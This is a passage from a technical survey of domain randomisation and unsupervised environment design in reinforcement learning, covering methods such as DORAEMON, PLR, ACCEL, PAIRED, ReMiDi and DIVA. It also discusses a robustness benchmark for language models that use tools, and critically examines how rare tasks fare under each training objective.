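The agents with fixed ranges had trained on the same wide uniform distribution used in the simulated test, so their training covered the test completely. Yet none of the ten policies learned anything useful. DORAEMON's results show that at least two thirds of these levels were solvable. The fixed-range agents therefore failed to learn, much like the randomised Half-Cheetah in the first section, and an easier start can prevent that kind of failure. DORAEMON also beat fixed wide ranges on six simulated benchmark tasks, even where its distribution ended up just as wide.

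The other comparisons are less certain. DORAEMON had four more successes than LSDR in 30 real runs, which could easily be chance. ADR grows its ranges slowly, so it might have caught up with more training. On two of the benchmark tasks, DORAEMON's agents got worse late in training, probably because of very hard or impossible levels, and Tiboni and colleagues kept the best policy found during training.

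For rare tasks, DORAEMON has the same weakness as the average return, because its success rate is also an average. Suppose an agent succeeds in 95% of common episodes but always fails on a task that makes up 1% of training. Its overall success rate is 94%, far above one half, so the distribution can keep widening and make that task even rarer. If the success rate falls too low, the program moves away from levels where the agent fails. This is sensible if those levels are impossible, like the steepest slopes, but harmful if they are hard but possible and common in deployment.

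The distribution with maximum entropy also depends on which parameter the engineer chooses to randomise. In the earlier sliding example, DORAEMON would move towards a uniform distribution of friction if the engineer randomises friction. If the engineer randomises stopping distance instead, it would move towards a uniform distribution of stopping distances, which has far more long slides.

A later application had mixed results. In *Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning*, Capuano, Peceli and Tiboni (2025) trained agents in simulation to make laser pulses as intense as possible. The hidden parameter was the B-integral, a measure of how strongly the amplifier distorts the pulse, which experts put at about 2. One agent trained with values drawn uniformly between 1.5 and 2.5. For another, DORAEMON could widen the distribution to between 1 and 3.5, and it eventually covered that whole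 range.

| B-integral in the test | Intensity with 1.5 to 2.5 | Intensity with DORAEMON |
|---|---|---|
| 1.68 | 88.7% | 86.0% |
| 2.08 | 86.1% | 85.1% |
| 2.87 | 79.3% | 79.3% |

The percentages are relative to the highest physically possible intensity. Even at 2.87, outside the hand-set range, the two agents' averages were equal. DORAEMON's agent reached 80% intensity there in four of ten episodes and the other agent in two, a difference too small to show which is better. Capuano and colleagues didn't train the same kind of agent on a fixed uniform range from 1 to 3.5, so it is unclear whether widening the range gradually made any difference.

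The paper also states that wider fixed ranges hurt performance, but its averages suggest the opposite. With a simpler version of the algorithm, the agent trained on the range from 1 to 3 had a higher average than the agent trained on 1.5 to 2.5 at all three test values. Widening the range reduces practice at any given setting much less with a single hidden parameter than with five or seventeen.

### Breadth that carries over to new problems

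The best argument for breadth is that training on many kinds of problems may help an agent handle kinds it has never met. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence of this in language models that use tools. Such a model reads a request, picks one of several programs, or tools, and calls it with suitable inputs, for example to look up a bank balance. In use, requests contain typos, two tools may have the same name, and servers fail.

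Zhou and colleagues defined 22 types of trouble. They could write 16 of them directly into training examples. The other six are runtime errors, such as a timeout or a rejected login, which appear only after the model has called a tool. The researchers took a published method for training a model with 3 billion parameters and replaced its roughly 4,000 clean examples with altered ones, drawn uniformly from the 16 types. They never trained on runtime errors. On clean requests, the new model was as accurate as the original, at 64.3% against 63.8%. On altered ones, the results were:

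| Kind of trouble | In training? | Accuracy after clean training | Accuracy after randomised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and rewording | Yes | 61.8% | 63.4% |
| Duplicate or redundant tools | Yes | 49.5% | 49.6% |
| Misleading hints about a tool's cost or speed | Yes | 18.8% | 31.2% |
| Runtime errors | No | 32.3% | 41.2% |

Runtime errors lowered accuracy by 31.5 percentage points after clean training and by 23.1 points after randomised training. The drop was about 27% smaller even though the randomised training included no examples of these errors. A second model, trained on an equal mix of clean and altered examples, did about as well on runtime errors.

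Zhou and colleagues attribute this to persistence. After an error, the original model often gave up and wrote a message to the user instead of calling a tool. Such cases fell from 380 to about 240, while wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462. Trying again is always the right response in this test, because only the first call fails. A real login error would usually recur if the model retried with the same credentials. In a separate test of the original model, accuracy after a timeout fell from 47.7% to 14.6% when the error could recur up to three times.

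The improvement also looks smaller when compared with the underlying model before any of this tool training. That model lost 23.7 points to runtime errors, almost the same as the 23.1 lost after randomised training. Clean training had increased the loss to 31.5. Perhaps varied examples mainly prevented the model from losing persistence it already had. The randomised model was still more accurate on runtime errors than the untrained one, at 41.2% against 37.1%.

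Another experiment measured how well training on other problems can replace training on the problem being tested, in this case misleading hints. Training on typos, rewording and duplicate or redundant tools raised accuracy on misleading hints from 18.8% to 23.0%. A training set of the same size that included misleading hints raised it to 30.3%. Training on the other problems therefore gave a little over a third of the improvement that came from including misleading hints.

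Duplicate names, by contrast, made up five of the 16 training types, yet average accuracy on those five was 47.3% after clean training and 47.1% after randomised training. One variant improved by about five points and the other four got slightly worse, all within the margin of error. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the model is too small to tell such tools apart. One model with 32 billion parameters lost no accuracy to this group of problems, but two others of that size lost 10 and 12 points, so size can't be the whole explanation.

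### Equal weight is also a choice

When the 16 types are drawn with equal probability, a problem's share of the training examples depends on how many types the researchers divided it into. Typos count as one type and get 6% of the examples, while duplicate names get 31% because they were split into five variants. Had duplicate names counted as one type among twelve, their share would have been 8%, and every other type would have had a third more examples. Since the duplicates brought no measurable gain, that might have been a better use of the same training budget.

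Equal weights don't reflect how often each problem occurs in practice either. Zhou and colleagues linked every type to a documented software fault or a published study, which is good evidence that such problems happen but not of how often they do. How much the training helps depends on those frequencies. If 90% of a service's requests with problems contain typos or unusual wording and 10% run into server errors, the randomised model would answer about 2 percentage points more of them correctly than the original. If the proportions are reversed, it would answer about 8 points more.

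## Can choosing levels by the agent's performance bring rare tasks back?

Instead of widening the ranges, designers can use the agent's own results to choose its training levels, an approach called unsupervised environment design (UED). A program tests the agent on many levels and trains it mostly on those where it seems to have the most to gain, so a level that the generator produces once in 10,000 draws can make up several per cent of training. This works only if the program can detect that the agent has much to gain from that level. In one set of mazes with a rare kind of obstacle, plain domain randomisation gave a success rate of 52%. Choosing levels by a good measure of potential gain raised the rate to 84%, and using a poor measure lowered it to 3%.

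### Four objectives and a locked cabinet

*Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that has to fetch a bowl from one of three cabinets without seeing where it is. The left cabinet is easy to reach, the middle one is harder, and the right one is locked. The table below uses these cabinets, with invented returns for three policies the robot can choose between. The last row gives the return of a specialist that knows where the bowl is.

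| Policy | Left (90% of levels) | Middle (5%) | Locked (5%) | Average | Worst case | Worst 10% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick search | 10 | 0 | −1 | **8.95** | −1 | −0.5 | 8 |
| Thorough search | 8 | 7 | −2 | 7.45 | −2 | **2.5** | **2** |
| Staying put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 10 |
| Specialist | 10 | 8 | 0 | | | | |

Domain randomisation maximises the average, so it leads to the quick search, which never finds a bowl in the middle cabinet. Two common alternatives replace the average with an extreme:

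$$\text{worst case: }\ \max_{\pi}\min_{\xi}V(\pi,\xi)\qquad\qquad \text{minimax regret: }\ \min_{\pi}\max_{\xi}\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,\xi)$$

Worst-case training produces a robot that stays put, because the locked cabinet can't be opened and trying loses points. This would happen even if the locked cabinet appeared in only one level in a million. Without the penalty for trying, all three policies would have a worst case of 0, so the objective would rank them equally.

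Under minimax regret, the robot searches thoroughly. The specialist earns nothing from the locked cabinet either, so a futile search there adds only 1 or 2 points of regret, and the choice of policy depends on the solvable levels. Unsolvable levels can still distort that choice if the robot doesn't recognise them. If a futile search broke the robot's arm and lost it 50 points, both kinds of search would have a regret of 50, and staying put would be best again.

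The column for the worst 10% shows the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is a policy's average return over its worst fraction α of levels. It lies between the worst case and the ordinary average. Among these three policies, staying put is best if α is below about 6%, and the quick search is best if α is above 25%. If locked cabinets made up 10% of levels instead of 5%, the worst 10% would all be locked cabinets, and the robot would stay put.

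In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) use CVaR to test the agent rather than to train it. They run the agent ten times on each of 10,000 random solvable levels and pick out the levels on which it did worst. They then run it again on those levels, so that bad luck in the first runs doesn't distort the result.

Neither the worst case nor the largest regret depends on how often a level occurs. The thorough search would still be the minimax-regret policy even if the bowl were in the middle cabinet in only one of a million levels. This makes the objective attractive for rare tasks, but a robot that only ever encounters left cabinets would lose 2 points per episode to a precaution it never needs.

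Lanier and colleagues keep worst-case return and exclude the impossible levels. The designer sets a threshold λ, and a level counts as feasible if some policy can earn at least λ there. An adversary, which is a program that picks levels to make the agent's score as low as possible, then plays for

$$U^{\lambda}(\pi,\xi)=\begin{cases}C & \text{if }\ \max_{\pi'}V(\pi',\xi)<\lambda\\ V(\pi,\xi) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

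where *C* is a large constant. An infeasible level gives the adversary a bad result however badly the agent does, so it learns to avoid such levels. With λ = 1, the locked cabinet drops out and the thorough search has the best worst case, at 7. With λ = 9, the middle cabinet drops out too, because even the specialist earns only 8 there, and the robot goes back to searching quickly. A threshold that is slightly too high can therefore remove exactly the hard, rare level that the designer was worried about.

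In a grid world and three simulated control tasks, Lanier and colleagues found that this objective gave better worst-case performance on feasible levels than plain worst-case training, domain randomisation or minimax regret. They compared near-optimal solutions of each objective, in environments where they could calculate which levels were feasible. In other environments, a program has to estimate the best possible return on every level the adversary proposes, which is also the main difficulty with regret.

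### How the programs find their levels

Mehta and colleagues introduced active domain randomisation (a different method from OpenAI's automatic domain randomisation) in 2019. It looks for parameter values that change the agent's behaviour. Policies propose parameters, and the agent runs both in levels with those parameters and in levels with the default ones. A classifier learns to tell the two kinds of run apart, and the policies earn more reward when it can more easily recognise runs in their levels. The agent trains on the proposed levels. But a large change in behaviour doesn't always mean the agent can improve. Training can't help a robot whose motors are too weak to move it, even though it behaves very differently from normal.

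PAIRED, by Dennis and colleagues (2020), aims at regret directly:

1. A generator network builds a level.
2. The agent attempts it, and so does a second agent, the antagonist.
3. The program takes the antagonist's return minus the agent's as an estimate of regret.
4. The generator and the antagonist learn to increase this difference, while the agent learns to increase its own return.

The generator gets no reward for an impossible level, since both agents fail. It also gets none for a level that requires a rare skill neither agent has learned. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, trained agents in mazes where a locked door sometimes blocks the way to the goal and the agent has to find a key. The antagonist trains on the same levels as the agent, so it is unlikely to have learned to use the key either. The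 estimated regret is then close to zero, and the generator gets almost no reward for building more of these mazes. PAIRED did extremely poorly on test mazes that required the key.

Prioritised level replay (PLR), by Jiang and colleagues (2021), needs neither a second agent nor a trained generator. It keeps a store of promising levels and alternates between two steps:

1. It draws new random levels, runs the agent on them and gives each a score that stands in for regret. A new level enters the store if it scores higher than the lowest one there.
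2. It draws levels from the store, trains the agent on them and updates their scores. High scores make a level more likely to come up, and so does a long time since its last use.

In the original version, the agent also learns from the new levels in step 1, but in the robust version, published later the same year, it learns only from replayed levels.

In their maze experiments, Rutherford and colleagues stored 8,000 levels for replay and made each level's chance of replay inversely proportional to its rank. The top level then gets about 10% of the replays and the top ten together get 31%, before the program shifts some weight to neglected levels. A level with a probability of one in 10,000 can thus become hundreds of times as common in training.

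ACCEL, by Parker-Holder and colleagues (2022), extends PLR by making small random edits to stored levels with high scores, such as adding or removing a few walls, and then scoring the results. Repeated edits can lead to a complicated level that the random generator would hardly ever produce directly, provided that the levels along the way also score well.

Rutherford and colleagues gave up on estimating regret and select levels that the agent solves some of the time. With their default settings, the program draws 5,000 random levels, runs the agent for 2,000 steps on each and records its success rate *p*. It keeps the 1,000 levels with the highest learnability,

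$$\text{learnability}=p\,(1-p)$$

and trains for 50 updates on an equal mix of these and new random levels. Then it starts again. The factor *p* is the chance of a success to learn from, and 1 − *p* is the room for improvement. Their product peaks at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time.

This score can't distinguish a level with a rare task that the agent always fails from an impossible level, because *p* is zero for both. Even if the agent succeeds once in a hundred attempts, ten attempts will contain no success 90% of the time.

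### Scores that preferred mastered levels

PLR and ACCEL have no specialist to compare the agent with, so they estimate regret from the agent's own runs. The two most common scores use the critic, the network that predicts returns. Maximum Monte Carlo subtracts the critic's prediction from the highest return the agent has achieved on the level. Positive value loss averages the amounts by which results exceeded the critic's predictions, counting shortfalls as zero.

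Rutherford and colleagues checked what these scores select. They recorded how often the agent could already solve the stored levels, averaged over training:

| Stored levels | Mean success rate | Mean learnability |
|---|---|---|
| PLR with maximum Monte Carlo | 84% | 0.02 |
| PLR with positive value loss | 85% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL with maximum Monte Carlo | 97% | 0.01 |
| Sampling for learnability | 59% | 0.22 |

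Methods meant to find the agent's weaknesses had filled their stores with levels it had mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect the cause is the critic, which has trouble predicting returns when the agent sees only a small part of its surroundings.

They also tested a score that is close to true regret, 1 − *p* on levels known to be solvable. In simulated robot navigation, agents trained with this score did about as well as those trained by learnability, and both did better on their worst levels than agents trained with the usual UED methods. This is good evidence that the problem was in the estimates of regret rather than in the idea of using regret. But the same score performed poorly when the program could also draw unsolvable levels. An unsolvable level has a true regret of zero but gets the highest score, because the agent never succeeds on it.

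### New scores since 2025

Mead and colleagues argue that both older scores overlook difficult levels. Maximum Monte Carlo needs at least one good run to reveal what is possible, and positive value loss rewards pleasant surprises, whereas a hard level mostly brings unpleasant ones. Their alternative, maximised negative advantage, starts from a lower bound on regret. For a deterministic level and an accurate critic *V*,

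$$\mathrm{Regret}\ \ge\ \max_{t}\Big[\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{k}r_k+\gamma^{t}V(s_t)\Big]-V(s_0)$$

where *s*_t is the situation after *t* steps and *r*_k the reward at step *k*. Suppose the critic expects a return of 0.2 at the start of a maze. The agent happens to pick up the key, at which point the critic expects 0.7, then wanders off and fails. Ignoring the discount, the agent could have repeated its steps as far as the key and carried on as usual from there. A return of 0.7 was within reach, so its regret is at least 0.5.

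The practical score averages such differences over the whole run. Since a real critic can predict too high a return on an impossible level, the program also sets the score to zero if the agent has never solved the level. The score therefore has the same weakness as learnability, because a rare task the agent has never solved scores zero.

Mead and colleagues tested the score on ordinary mazes, on mazes that require a key and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto marked squares. The figures are average success rates on hand-designed levels over eight training runs:

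| Training | Ordinary mazes | Key mazes | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 76% | 52% | 0% |
| Sampling for learnability | 88% | 68% | 2% |
| PLR, positive value loss | 75% | 3% | 13% |
| PLR, maximum Monte Carlo | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| PLR, maximised negative advantage | 92% | 84% | 36% |
| ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 86% | 72% | 51% |
| ACCEL, maximised negative advantage | 91% | 90% | 21% |

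The key mazes are the most direct test of rare tasks here. The random generator places a key and a door in every training maze, but the door seldom blocks the only way to the goal, so most training mazes can be solved without the key. All the test mazes require it. PLR with either of the older scores did worse than plain randomisation, but with the new score it did much better, so the choice of score mattered more than the decision to replay levels.

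In Sokoban, though, ACCEL did far better with maximum Monte Carlo than with this score. Mead and colleagues point out that most random Sokoban levels are impossible and that many of the others are hard. A score that picks out the hardest levels may be less useful when hard levels are already common.

Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, use neither returns nor predictions and measure how much a level changes the network. The program makes a provisional update from one run on the level, records the change in the weights, Δθ, and discards the update. The reasoning is that a small step of size α along the gradient *g* changes the weights by α*g*, and so improves the return on that level by about

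$$\alpha\,\lVert g\rVert^{2}=\frac{\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^{2}}{\alpha}$$

On 12 hand-designed mazes, agents trained this way had an average success rate of 83%, compared with 70% for PLR, 65% for both robust PLR and ACCEL, and 60% for domain randomisation. But Yuan and colleagues chose their settings by performance on the same mazes, which may have inflated the result. In theory, a level with erratic outcomes can also score highly even if the agent has nothing to learn from it. The program has only a noisy estimate of *g*, and the expected square of that estimate is ‖*g*‖² plus the estimate's variance.

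### A guarantee that training settles down

Minimax regret has attractive guarantees, but the theory behind PAIRED and PLR promises them only if training reaches an equilibrium, in which neither the agent nor the level-chooser can do better by changing course. Nothing ensured that it would. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, gave the first proof of convergence in the field. They replace the level-building network with a list of probabilities *y*, one for each of a fixed set of levels, and solve

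$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{y}\ \sum_i y_i\,s(\pi,\xi_i)+\alpha\,\mathcal H(y)$$

where *s* is the level's score and the entropy 𝓗 rewards spreading the probability out. Without the entropy term, all of the probability could jump to whichever level has the highest score. With it, the best choice for a given policy is roughly

$$y_i\propto e^{\,s(\pi,\xi_i)/\alpha}$$

which shifts smoothly as the policy improves. At α = 0.05, a level with a regret 0.1 higher than another gets about seven times its probability.

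If the agent learns much more slowly than the level probabilities adjust, the algorithm provably reaches a policy that small changes can no longer improve noticeably. That policy may still be poor, since larger changes could improve it. The proof also requires *s* to be regret or negative return, and it covers only the levels on the list. Every level on the list keeps a minimum probability, so a rare one can't vanish from it. But if the list holds 4,000 random levels, a task with a probability of one in 10,000 has only a 33% chance of being on it.

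The version that Monette and colleagues use in most experiments lacks the guarantee. It trains with PPO, may swap levels in and out, and can use other scores, including an extension of learnability to tasks that don't simply end in success or failure. In ordinary mazes, where a program can calculate the exact regret, this version clearly outperformed all other methods on the agent's worst levels when it used regret as the score. In XLand-Minigrid, a large collection of grid-world tasks with varying rules, it beat earlier methods only when it used learnability.

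### When plain randomisation keeps up

In several comparisons, plain domain randomisation did at least as well as these methods. When Rutherford and colleagues trained four robots to navigate around one another, PLR and ACCEL did no better than randomisation, though sampling for learnability did. Yuan and colleagues found that randomisation beat all three older methods in Craftax, a survival game with monsters and underground floors. Average rewards on 20 test levels were 27.7 for domain randomisation, 25.4 for PLR, 23.8 for robust PLR and 22.7 for ACCEL. Only their own method did better, with 31.2. The paper gives two different values for this method's summary score on Craftax, 0.694 and 0.750, but the method ranks first with either.

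The poor scores described above are one explanation, and tuning may be another. Rutherford and colleagues adjusted the learning algorithm's settings until domain randomisation worked well, then used the same settings for every method. This makes domain randomisation a strong baseline, but the other methods might have done better with their own settings. In Craftax, Yuan and colleagues gave domain randomisation its own learning rate.

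Some environments also leave little to gain from choosing levels. Rutherford and colleagues found hardly any difference between the methods when mazes had at most 30 walls instead of 60. Monette and colleagues cite earlier work in which plain randomisation was competitive in simple environments and fell behind in complex ones. Craftax doesn't fit this pattern, because it is far more complex than a maze. They mention a better explanation in a footnote, which is that the test levels in Craftax come from the same distribution as the training levels. Domain randomisation then maximises what the test measures, and any selection of levels moves training away from the test distribution.

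Such a test also can't show much about rare tasks, since failing at them hardly lowers the average. In Rutherford and colleagues' single-robot experiment, all methods had similar success rates over all solvable levels, and sampling for learnability did better only on each agent's worst levels.

Choosing levels by the agent's performance takes extra time. On XLand-Minigrid, Monette and colleagues' runs took 2.7 hours with domain randomisation, 3.5 hours with their own method and 9.3 hours with sampling for learnability, which has to test 40,000 levels per refresh. In two of their environments, Rutherford and colleagues gave their method fewer training updates to compensate for the extra time, and it still performed better than the alternatives.

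### A level has to turn up before replay can repeat it

Replay can only repeat levels that the generator has already produced. If a task has a probability of one in 10,000 per level, a batch of 5,000 random levels has a 39% chance of containing it, so a program that draws many batches will soon find it. At one in a million, the chance is 0.5%. Replay has almost nothing to select if the generator hardly varies the relevant feature, or if it seldom produces the levels that would expose a proxy goal.

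Mead and colleagues saw replay run into this problem when they enlarged the training mazes but kept the same test mazes. They compared PLR and ACCEL with DEGen, their own method, which trains a generator. All three used the new score:

| Size of training mazes | PLR | ACCEL | DEGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 × 13 | 84% | 90% | 93% |
| 17 × 17 | 77% | 57% | 78% |
| 21 × 21 | 43% | 31% | 80% |

They attribute the decline to useful levels being harder to draw at random in a larger maze. Shorter training could also explain the drop from 13 to 17 squares, since they trained only half as long on the two larger sizes. But they trained equally long at 17 and 21, and DEGen's results show that an agent can still learn the skill in the largest mazes. At 17 squares, PLR did as well as DEGen.

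ACCEL's edits did not solve this problem in mazes with doors. In Sokoban, an edit can add or remove one box and its target, so the difficulty can rise gradually. But a door doesn't affect a maze until it blocks the way, and then the agent suddenly needs a skill it may never have practised.

DEGen builds the maze while the agent explores it. Whenever new squares come into view, the generator fills them in, and it receives reward throughout the episode. A generator that builds the whole maze in advance gets a single score at the end, and that score doesn't show which of its choices mattered. In Mead and colleagues' tests, that kind of generator reached only 8% on the key mazes. DEGen takes 26 hours to train, compared with 7 for PLR. It also requires knowing which parameters determine what the agent is about to see, which is easy in a grid but hard for a robot or a three-dimensional game.

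### Regret that no policy can remove

Choosing levels by regret can also give a rare task too much weight. For the two closed doors discussed earlier, the minimax-regret policy is to toss a coin, which has a regret of 0.5 in both levels, even if B occurs only once in 10,000 episodes. The robot gives up half of its expected return in nearly every episode to halve its expected loss in the rare episodes with B. More training cannot reduce this worst-case regret.

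*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that levels where the agent cannot reduce its regret can take over training. In one example, the agent must choose between the two arms of a T-shaped maze without any clue, and scores 1 for the correct arm and −1 for the wrong one. Choosing at random scores 0 on average, while an agent trained for that maze would score 1, so the regret stays at 1. The generator also produces ordinary mazes, where the maximum score is 0.9, so even an agent that fails all of them has a regret of only 0.9. A program that always selects the levels with the highest regret will therefore keep choosing T-mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn, and neglect the ordinary mazes that the agent could learn to solve.

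Choosing levels by regret can produce a useless agent, as in a game with 64 levers. One lever is correct, and the agent either sees which one or has to guess. When the answer is visible, the agent scores 1 for the correct lever and −1 for any other. When it is hidden, the scores are 10 and −10. Random guessing on a hidden answer has a regret of about 19.7, while the regret on a visible answer is at most 2. Robust PLR with exact regret therefore trained the agent almost entirely on hidden answers, and the agent then guessed at random even when it could see the correct lever.

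Beukman and colleagues propose a remedy called ReMiDi. It first trains on the levels with the highest regret, as usual. After a while, it sets aside these levels and any others that look the same to the agent as these, then trains on the rest without changing what the agent does in situations it might meet in the levels set aside. It repeats this for several rounds. If each round reaches an equilibrium, the largest regret over all levels stays at its minimum, and the largest regret among the remaining levels cannot rise. In the lever game, the agent learned to pull the visible lever every time. In a simulated walking task mixed with unguessable levels, a four-legged robot scored 257 with ReMiDi and −50 with robust PLR.

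ReMiDi requires knowing which sequences of observations a level can produce, and Beukman and colleagues could calculate this exactly only because they had built the environments themselves. They designed these environments to show the problem, and they acknowledge that it has caused little trouble in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy can often do well on every level. Another is that the usual estimates of regret are too inaccurate to identify the hopeless levels consistently, so the problem may become more common as the estimates improve.

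Switching to learnability helps in the lever example but not in the T-maze. An agent that guesses among 64 levers succeeds so rarely that the levels with hidden answers have a learnability of only 0.015. In the T-maze, guessing succeeds half the time, which gives the highest learnability a level can have.

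## What happens when the generator almost never produces the tasks that matter?

Replay helps little when the generator almost never produces the task. A program can instead search the generator's settings for levels with the missing feature. Costales and Nikolaidis did this in 2024 with a method called DIVA. In three environments with deliberately unhelpful generators, agents trained with DIVA outperformed those trained with domain randomisation, robust PLR and ACCEL. But an engineer has to specify which features matter and supply sample values from deployment. Several groups have since used language models to write levels as code, which can create situations that no setting of the original generator allows. In one complex game, this taught agents skills that no other method did. There is less evidence that this approach covers the tasks that matter in a particular deployment.

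### Three generators that hide their variety

DIVA's test environments are GridNav, Alchemy and Racing, whose altered generators the section on parameterisation described. In each case, the agents trained on one distribution and took their test on another:

| Environment | What the altered generator mostly produces | What the test contains | Main features that DIVA used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridNav | Goals near the middle row | Goals across the whole grid | Horizontal and vertical position of the goal |
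| Alchemy | Stones that all start in the same state | Stones with widely varied starting states | Variety of the starting states, average distance from the most valuable state |
| Racing | Tracks with little curvature | Tracks through 12 well-scattered points | Total change of direction, horizontal centre of the track |

The version of the Alchemy generator with two genes per coordinate, mentioned earlier, comes from a conversion error in some copies of the paper, where a label shows a 2 instead of an 8. The contradiction about whether the stones start near (0,0,0) or (1,1,1) is in the paper itself. Coverage is equally poor either way, because almost every stone starts in one corner of the cube. The agent would practise different things, though, because a stone at (0,0,0) has to gain all three coordinates to reach the full value that a stone at (1,1,1) can be cashed in for immediately.

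For Racing, Costales and Nikolaidis write that meaningful variety is 32 times less likely than under the test distribution. Some copies print a stray "12" after this number, but the factor is 32. That fits a single control point, which has a one in 32 chance of landing in the small central region where points keep their relative positions. Variety that needs all 12 points in that region has a probability of one in 32¹², or about one in a billion billion.

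All the agents used VariBAD, a learning method in which a recurrent network gives the agent a memory by summarising what it has seen of the current level, including earlier episodes on it. On each race track, for example, an agent drove two episodes and could use the first to prepare for the second. This memory doesn't help much if the agent has learned to expect the wrong levels. An agent that has only found goals near the middle row has no reason to search the outer rows.

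### How DIVA searches

DIVA uses quality-diversity search, a kind of evolutionary algorithm that collects many different solutions instead of a single best one. It works as follows:

1. The engineer names the features and supplies sample values from deployment, 100 by default. DIVA doesn't need the levels behind these values. For a household robot, Costales and Nikolaidis point out, data on the sizes and styles of real houses are easier to get than simulator settings that reproduce them. The program then fits a normal or a uniform distribution to each feature, whichever matches the samples better.
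2. The program draws 1,000 or 2,000 random levels and measures their features. It places them in an archive, a grid in which each cell stands for one combination of feature values and holds at most one level. At first, the grid spans both the random levels and the target values.
3. It makes slightly altered copies of stored levels, builds them and measures their features. A copy that belongs in an empty cell goes into the archive. If the cell is already full, a second criterion decides which level stays. In GridNav and Alchemy, this criterion simply favours newer levels.
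4. As the search goes on, the program increasingly copies levels that lie closer to the target values. Costales and Nikolaidis found this step necessary only in Alchemy, where it sped up the search enormously.
5. The program sets up a second archive that spans only the target values, and continues to fill it. In GridNav, the search starts at this stage.
6. The agent trains on levels from the archive.

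In the last step, the probability of each stored level comes from the fitted distributions. For the level ξ_*c* in a filled cell *c*, it is

$$P(\xi_c)\ \propto\ \prod_i \hat p_i\big(\varphi_i(c)\big)$$

where φ_*i*(*c*) is the value of feature *i* in that cell and *p̂*_i is the distribution fitted to the feature's samples. Training therefore follows the estimated frequencies in deployment, and the generator's own frequencies no longer matter.

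The search can reach very rare levels because it keeps partial successes. Suppose each possible sum of GridNav's 24 genes has its own archive cell. A random draw gives the highest sum, 24, once in 282 billion levels. But if the archive already holds a level with a sum of 23, only one gene has to change. With GridNav's mutation rate of 10% per gene, and a fresh random value for each gene that mutates, about one copy of that level in 150 reaches 24.

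The same reasoning applies to Alchemy. A random draw has to get three coordinates right at once to produce a stone at (1,1,1), which happens once in 16.8 million stones. A search that redrew the genes for one coordinate at a time and kept every success would need about 256 tries per coordinate, or 768 in total. DIVA's mutations are less orderly, but its archive also benefits from keeping partial successes.

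This works only if the features reflect partial progress. If a feature changed only once all 24 of a stone's genes were 1, the archive would have no intermediate levels to keep, and the search would be little better than guessing. ACCEL had the same problem with locked doors. Costales and Nikolaidis state this requirement as an assumption that a search can feasibly find the variety.

### Results in the three environments

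DIVA never runs the agent during its search, whereas replay has to run it on every new level to compute a score. To make up for DIVA's search, Costales and Nikolaidis gave robust PLR and ACCEL extra simulation steps for scoring levels:

| | GridNav | Alchemy | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps for every method | 4.8 million | 4.8 million | 20 million |
| Levels built during DIVA's search | 4 million | 2.75 million | 10 million |
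| Extra steps for robust PLR and ACCEL | 9.6 million | 9.6 million | 40 million |

Robust PLR and ACCEL ran the agent for three times as many steps in total as DIVA did. In GridNav, Costales and Nikolaidis measured coverage as the share of the target region that a set of levels fills. As the number of genes increased, random sampling covered less of the region, while DIVA continued to capture the variety of goals. With 24 genes, neither robust PLR nor ACCEL found that variety during training. In Alchemy, the features of DIVA's levels came close to the target distribution, and in Racing, DIVA's tracks had far more varied curves than random tracks.

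DIVA's agents also earned higher returns on the test levels than agents trained with domain randomisation, robust PLR or ACCEL in all three environments. They succeeded more often in GridNav and completed more tracks in Racing. An agent trained directly on the test distribution served as the reference for what the learning method could achieve. The main results come from five training runs per method. Costales and Nikolaidis plot them without a table of values, so the ranking of the methods is clearer than the size of the gaps between them.

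In Alchemy, changing DIVA's mutation rate made little difference to the result. Cutting the search to 10,000 updates in each stage lowered the return somewhat, but DIVA still beat the other methods. Each check used three training runs.

The comparison favours DIVA in two ways. First, only DIVA had information about the test distribution. Costales and Nikolaidis chose its features partly by looking at where the random levels differed most from the target. For Racing, they measured 14 features and found a good pair by trial and error, inspecting the tracks that each archive produced. They acknowledge this and call the approach semi-supervised. The experiments therefore show how much such information helps, but they can't show that DIVA is better for an engineer who lacks it.

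The second is that robust PLR and ACCEL scored levels by positive value loss, which later studies found to be a poor guide to where an agent can improve. A better score would hardly have helped PLR in the most extreme cases, because PLR cannot select a level that the generator never produces. It might have helped ACCEL, which edits stored levels. An agent that has mastered goals near the middle would learn most from goals slightly further out, so a good score could have led the edits outwards step by step.

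It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from mutation and how much from sorting levels by their features. DIVA built four million levels in GridNav. The same number of random draws would include more than 5,000 with goals in the outer half of the range, and would probably reach sums of about 19 in either direction. Sorting these levels by goal position and training evenly across the positions would correct most of the distribution, but no agent in the comparison trained on such a collection. In Racing, sorting wouldn't be enough if the test required all 12 points to lie in the central region, because ten million random tracks would almost certainly include none that did.

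### The authors built the bad generators themselves

The most obvious objection is that Costales and Nikolaidis created the problem that DIVA solves. They call their parameterisations contrived, and built them because published environments usually come with carefully designed ones. So designers can evidently build good generators, at least for the environments that get published. But DIVA is meant to replace that careful design work, which gets harder as simulators become more complex. Poor distributions also occur outside contrived examples, as the default friction settings of the bicycle's simulator and the key mazes of Mead and colleagues show.

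An engineer who can name the missing feature can often fix the generator directly. In GridNav, a program could draw the goal's row at random without using the genes. DIVA is more useful when the feature is easy to measure on a finished level but hard to set in advance. For example, a program can quickly check whether a locked door blocks every route to the goal, but a generator that places walls one at a time can't easily control this.

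### What the deployment samples can miss

With five samples instead of 100, DIVA estimated the target distribution in Alchemy less accurately, but its agents still clearly beat the others. Five samples were probably enough because the features in Alchemy follow a bell-shaped distribution, which a mean and a variance describe well.

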